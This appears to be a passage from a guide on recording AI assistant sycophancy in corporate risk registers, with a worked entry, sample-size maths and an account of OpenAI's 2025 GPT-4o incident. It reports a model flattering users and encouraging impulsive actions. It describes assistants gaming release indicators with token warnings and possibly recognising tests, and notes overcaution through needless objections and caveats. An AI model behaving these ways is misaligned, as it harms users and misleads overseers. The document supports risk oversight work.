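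An organisation that wants to keep its matrix can redefine severity as the total harm to everyone affected in a year. Suppose severity 1 means a loss of less than one healthy life-year, each higher category covers harms ten times larger, and severity 5 means more than 1,000. Risk A is practically certain and loses about 1,370 life-years, so it scores 5 × 5 = 25, which is red. The breach in Risk B would do about as much harm if it happened, but its likelihood is only 2, so it scores 10, which is amber. Even if Risk A lost only 85 life-years, it would score 15 and stay red. The scale's weakness is that its top category has no upper limit, so a team could cut the harm from 9,000 life-years to 1,100 without changing the score.

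A fully quantitative register would show that improvement and let directors compare remedies by cost. If retraining the assistant cost £500,000 and halved the harm from Risk A, the company would pay about £730 for each healthy life-year saved. But a register of 30 risks, with three or four uncertain numbers for each, would need around a hundred estimates, and many would be little better than guesses.

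A team can measure how often its assistant validates bad decisions, and stop a release that makes this more common. To use this indicator, the team doesn't need to know how often validation leads to a loss, which is the least certain number in the estimate for Risk A. But the indicator can't replace an estimate of the total harm, because it doesn't show whether sycophancy deserves more money than data security.

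A company with a popular assistant should probably combine these designs. It could rate every risk in one matrix with population bands, then calculate ranges for the few chronic risks in the top bands and attach an indicator to each one. A small firm that uses someone else's model might manage only the bands and a yearly sample of conversations.

### The UK's separate analysis of chronic risks

The British government uses separate documents for acute and chronic risks. Its *National Risk Register 2026* covers acute risks and assesses the likelihood and potential impact of each. *About the National Risk Register*, a government page written for the 2023 edition, explains that the register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk so that emergency planners know what to prepare for. The government left chronic risks out to keep the register useful to those planners.

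Since July 2025, the UK Government has had a separate assessment for chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It lists 26, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI, although the assessment of end-to-end encryption was still under review. Officials judged traditional probabilistic impact assessments "less effective" for systemic, enduring risks, so they gathered evidence, asked experts to challenge it, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another. Each entry describes the current evidence, some vulnerabilities and mitigations, the likely short-term trend and the longer-term uncertainties. The AI entry also has a diagram linking AI to acute risks such as cyberattacks.

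These entries suit slow harms because nobody has to say that the damage will happen on a particular date. But without scores, a reader can't tell whether AI is a more serious risk than plant pests, or compare either with a flood in the National Risk Register. The government suggests that organisations hold workshops on combinations of chronic risks and then choose their three most important interventions, so each organisation has to set priorities without a common measure.

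The government could have given numbers for some chronic risks. For pollution, which is on the list, it already had COMEAP's estimate of the years of life lost. A chronic register could at least give a range where researchers have one.

An AI company that copied the British approach would also need to review its entries more often, because it may change its assistant every few weeks, while the government plans its next analysis before the end of the current Parliament. A company could also keep a chronic register and still leave out sycophancy. The British AI entry covers biased outputs, disinformation, cybercrime and job losses, but not flattery or emotional dependence.

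### A completed entry for Risk A

Here is how the company in the example might complete its entry in December 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Risk** | The assistant validates bad decisions, and some people suffer losses that honest advice would have prevented |
| **Unit of assessment** | All users over one year |
| **Exposure** | 100 million users and 1 billion advice conversations a year, with about 50 million validations of bad decisions |
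| **Total harm** | Median about 1,400 healthy life-years a year, 95% range 85 to 22,000; average about 3,700 |
| **Harm per person** | One healthy day on average for about 500,000 people; number of serious cases not estimated |
| **Most affected groups** | People who ask for advice daily (17% chance of harm in a year, compared with 0.5% for the average user); probably people in a crisis; users' families |
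| **Duration** | The behaviour continues until the company changes the assistant; a loss can last from a day to several years |
| **Reversibility** | The company can retrain the assistant within weeks but cannot restore most lost savings or friendships |
| **Trend** | Unknown, because this is the first sample |
| **Evidence quality** | Good for the number of conversations, fair for the share that validate a bad decision, poor for how often this causes a loss and how large the loss is |
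| **Indicator and threshold** | Share of sampled advice conversations that validate a bad decision, now 5%; a measured rise of 0.7 percentage points stops a release |
| **Planned measures** | Train the next version to question risky plans, and test whether this makes it criticise sensible ones |
| **Owner** | Head of the assistant product, who can delay a release; the risk team runs the measurements |
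| **Next review** | 1 March 2027, and before any new model version or change to the assistant's memory |

Even with the wide range for total harm, there is about a 92% chance that Risk A is larger than the breach. Lowering the severity score because the evidence is poor would confuse the size of the harm with how well it is known. The range and the evidence field already record that uncertainty.

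When the team fills in the trend, it should report exposure and behaviour separately. Suppose that next year the assistant validates bad decisions in only 4% of advice conversations, but users have 1.5 billion of these conversations. The assistant would validate 60 million bad decisions instead of 50 million, even though its behaviour had improved.

### Scale, scope and irremediability

Several fields in the entry match criteria that companies already use for human rights. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should judge the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is the number of people affected, and irremediability is how hard it would be to return those people to a situation at least as good as before.

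| UN criterion | Fields in the entry | Risk A |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Harm per person, duration | Usually minor, with an unknown number of serious cases |
| **Scope** | Exposure, number of people harmed | About 500,000 people a year |
| **Irremediability** | Reversibility | Low for a wasted day, high for an ended marriage |

A company can use these criteria without claiming that flattery violates anyone's human rights. They separate the gravity of a harm from the number of victims, and they consider whether the victims can recover, not only whether the company can fix its product. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a United Nations guide to the principles, counts financial compensation only to the extent that it can restore the victim's situation. By that standard, refunding a user's subscription would remedy very little.

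The guide also separates the risk to people from the risk to the company. This matters for sycophancy because a man who loses his savings after bad advice may cost the company nothing and even keep paying for the assistant. If a register's impact scale covers only fines, lost revenue and reputation, Risk A could score close to zero.

For human rights risks, the guide gives severity more weight than probability, which mainly helps determine what to address first. But it has no formula for combining scale with scope, so two companies could agree that Risk A does minor harm to 500,000 people and still disagree about whether that is severe. An assessor can use the UN criteria to describe the harm but still needs the estimated total.

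Other principles apply to how the company uses the entry. Under them, companies should carry out assessments before major decisions such as a product launch, and periodically afterwards. They should also assign responsibility at the appropriate level, provide a budget, and track their response with quantitative and qualitative indicators. That tracking should include feedback from the people affected, and the follow-up questions suggested earlier for users would provide it.

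### Why a review should not wait for an incident

Risk A would probably never trigger a rule to reopen an entry after an incident, because the assistant harms about 1,400 people a day and no day is noticeably worse than the one before. Lawsuits are a late and incomplete signal. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that by February 2026 a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, but people who lose an evening or a day to bad advice are unlikely to sue.

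OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 should have been easier to catch than a gradual change, because the flattery increased suddenly, but the company still released it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

None of the company's release tests for the update had measured sycophancy. The automated test results generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update in a small A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Safety tests could block a release, but they focused on malicious users and a few high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

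Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company chose to go with the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI already had a written policy against sycophancy but no test to enforce it before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, had an entire section on sycophancy.

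The A/B test measured approval through thumbs-up ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Flattery can improve all of these, so a favourable result was weak evidence against sycophancy. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. In its early assessment, this change and others, such as better use of memory, had each looked beneficial but together may have weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

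OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the update reached a great many people in just a few days.

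Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give testers' impressions more weight and let volunteers try some models early. When it released GPT-5 later that year, OpenAI reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy.

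These changes make another sudden failure less likely. They may do less against flattery that increases a little with each of ten updates, because neither testers nor users would see a sharp contrast between one version and the next.

### How OpenAI tests for emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, checking for signs that someone is becoming exclusively attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy but differs from it, since an assistant can encourage dependence while giving accurate advice.

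The company has used four kinds of test, which answer different questions.

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Difficult fixed conversations, October 2025** | Share of replies that follow the policy on emotional reliance | Rose from 50.7% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version |
| **Small live trials, November 2025** | Rate of bad replies among real users | GPT-5.1 Instant seemed worse than its predecessor, with low statistical confidence |
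| **Simulated users, March 2026** | Share of replies that follow the policy during long, changing conversations | 85.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, 95.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 98.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| **Replayed real conversations, March 2026** | Estimated rate of bad replies in ordinary use | 0.016% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.010% for GPT-5.4 Thinking |

The difficult conversations come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). As with OpenAI's mental health test, the failure rates don't apply to normal use, and the improvement may be smaller there. Failures on this test fell by 95%, but OpenAI estimated that they fell by about 80% in real conversations.

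The next release showed how hard it can be to act on such results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October model, both on the difficult conversations and in the live trials. It still did better than the August model. The live trials were small and bad replies are rare, so the estimates had wide error bars. OpenAI released the model and continued measuring, but the addendum does not specify how large a decline would have stopped the release. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on the difficult conversations but clearly better in live use.

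A fixed conversation can't show what a model would do over many turns. OpenAI therefore introduced simulated users who react to each reply (*GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*, 2026). The score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with the policy, so the unit of assessment matters here too. If each conversation had 20 replies and failures were independent, a score of 98.5% could mean that about a quarter of conversations contained at least one bad reply. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the share of conversations affected lower.

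For the replay test, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes taking real conversations with personal details removed, having the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelling the results automatically. This method would suit Risk A well, because both versions respond to the same users and questions. But the old model wrote the earlier replies, so the test can't show whether the new model would have had a worse influence on the user over ten turns.

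OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests of emotional reliance for users under 18, with stricter limits than for adults. It also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and test questions change. To track a trend, a company has to run old and new models on the same test.

Outside tests are a useful check on a company's own tests. Axios reports that the company Mpathic tested six major models with role plays designed by clinicians. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk appeared subtly or developed over a long conversation. None of these tests measures how many people became dependent or came to harm.

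### Setting a threshold

For Risk A, the indicator is the share of advice conversations in which the assistant validates a bad decision, currently 5%. With a billion conversations a year, a rise to 6% would mean 10 million more validations. If 1% of those each led to the loss of a healthy day, people would lose another 100,000 days, twice the yearly average for the breach.

To detect the rise, the team compares a random sample of conversations from each version. The number it needs per version is approximately

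n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% two-sided significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size. With rates of 5% and 6%, the formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001 ≈ 8,150

| Rise to detect, from 5% | Conversations needed per version | Extra validations a year |
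|---|---|---|
| **To 5.5%** | 31,200 | 5 million |
| **To 6%** | 8,150 | 10 million |
| **To 7%** | 2,200 | 20 million |
| **To 10%** | 430 | 50 million |

A team that reads only 430 conversations per version can therefore expect to detect a doubling of the rate but will miss most smaller rises. Rarer behaviour needs much larger samples. OpenAI would need about 145,000 replies per version to detect a doubling of the 0.016% rate of bad replies on emotional reliance, which helps explain the wide error bars in its small trials.

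With 8,150 conversations per version, a measured rise becomes statistically significant at about 0.7 percentage points. The company should set its threshold there rather than at 1 point. If the true rise is exactly 1 point, sampling error will put the measured rise below 1 point about half the time, and a 1-point threshold would miss it. A 0.7-point threshold would miss it only a fifth of the time.

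People would need more than 800 hours to read both samples, at three minutes per conversation. A language model could label the conversations faster, but its mistakes would make the difference between the two versions harder to detect. If it recognised 80% of the conversations that validated a bad decision and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, the team would need nearly 18,000 conversations per version.

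Replaying the same conversations through both versions can save much of this work, because differences between users no longer add noise to the comparison. Suppose both versions validate the bad decision in 4% of conversations, only the old version does in another 1%, and only the new version does in another 2%. The team would need about 2,350 conversations, with two replies to label in each.

It should also compare each version with a fixed baseline, such as the version in use when it wrote the entry. Suppose five updates each raise the rate by 0.2 points. Each has about an 8% chance of triggering the alarm when compared with the version before it, so all five would probably pass, even though together they raise the rate by a full point.

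The team should agree on the response before it sees any results. For Risk A, it might hold a release that crosses the threshold until engineers correct the model or a named director accepts the extra harm in writing. It also needs a rule for inconclusive results, such as collecting more conversations before release, because "no significant increase" could mean only that the sample was too small.

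### Gaming and overcorrection

Once a release depends on an indicator, people have a reason to improve the number in the easiest way they can. Engineers could train the assistant on conversations much like those in the test. The assistant might learn to add a token warning before endorsing the plan. For example, it might tell the man with the restaurant that accounts can be useful and then praise his loyalty. A labeller who looks only for a warning would count this as honest advice. Someone could also narrow the definition of a bad decision, so that the rate falls even though the assistant hasn't changed.

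To prevent this, the risk team should keep some test conversations secret from the people who train the model, and relabel a sample from the old version whenever the definition changes. It should also check real conversations, because models can sometimes recognise a test. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra.

A team can also lower the indicator too far. An assistant that objected to every plan would never validate a bad one, but it would be useless and might talk people out of good decisions. Suppose that one in ten of a billion advice conversations concerns a bad decision, and that retraining cuts the number of bad decisions the assistant validates from 50 million to 25 million. If the new version also objects needlessly in an extra 3% of the 900 million conversations about sensible decisions, it adds 27 million mistakes of another kind. Whether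 users are better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The company therefore needs a second indicator, the share of users with sensible plans whom the assistant wrongly discourages. In its safety work, OpenAI similarly measures whether GPT-6 Astra refuses harmless requests or adds excessive or judgemental caveats.

Changes can also affect other kinds of harm. OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 Instant partly to give fewer unnecessary caveats. On the tests with simulated users, its score for emotional reliance improved from 95.2% to 99.2% compared with GPT-5.2 Instant, but its score for self-harm fell from 92.0% to 91.1%. It also did worse on the fixed self-harm test. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm in online experiments, and the results don't show that removing caveats caused the decline. Still, a release decision should not depend on one indicator, because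 one score can improve while another gets worse.

### Who owns the risk

Several groups can affect how often an assistant flatters people. Researchers choose the training signals, product managers decide how the assistant uses memory, and a safety team writes the tests. Each can reasonably think that someone else is responsible for the overall rate. The register should therefore name one person who has the authority to delay a release and the budget to fix the problem.

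For Risk A this is the head of the product, who has a conflict of interest if the company judges her by how much people use the assistant, so the risk team draws and labels the sample. If she and the risk team disagree about the result, a director outside the product team should decide.

An organisation that uses another company's model can't retrain it but still needs someone to own the risk. That person can change the assistant's instructions, limit what it remembers about users and test new versions before switching to them. The UN principles advise companies to use whatever influence they have over a supplier, try to increase it if it is too weak, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. For example, an organisation could make sycophancy test results a condition of renewing its contract.

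### Checklist for a reviewer

- Do likelihood and severity refer to the same unit, and do other entries use it too?
- Does the entry cover harm to users and their families as well as losses to the organisation?
- Can you find the number of people exposed, the harm per person and a range for the total?
- Has anyone replaced a missing estimate with a zero or a low score?
- What would have happened without the behaviour, and how does the assessor know?
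- Is the sample large enough to detect a rise that would matter?
- Does the team compare new versions with a fixed baseline, and also measure needless disagreement?
- Who can stop a release, and does someone else measure the indicator?
- When is the next review if no incident happens?
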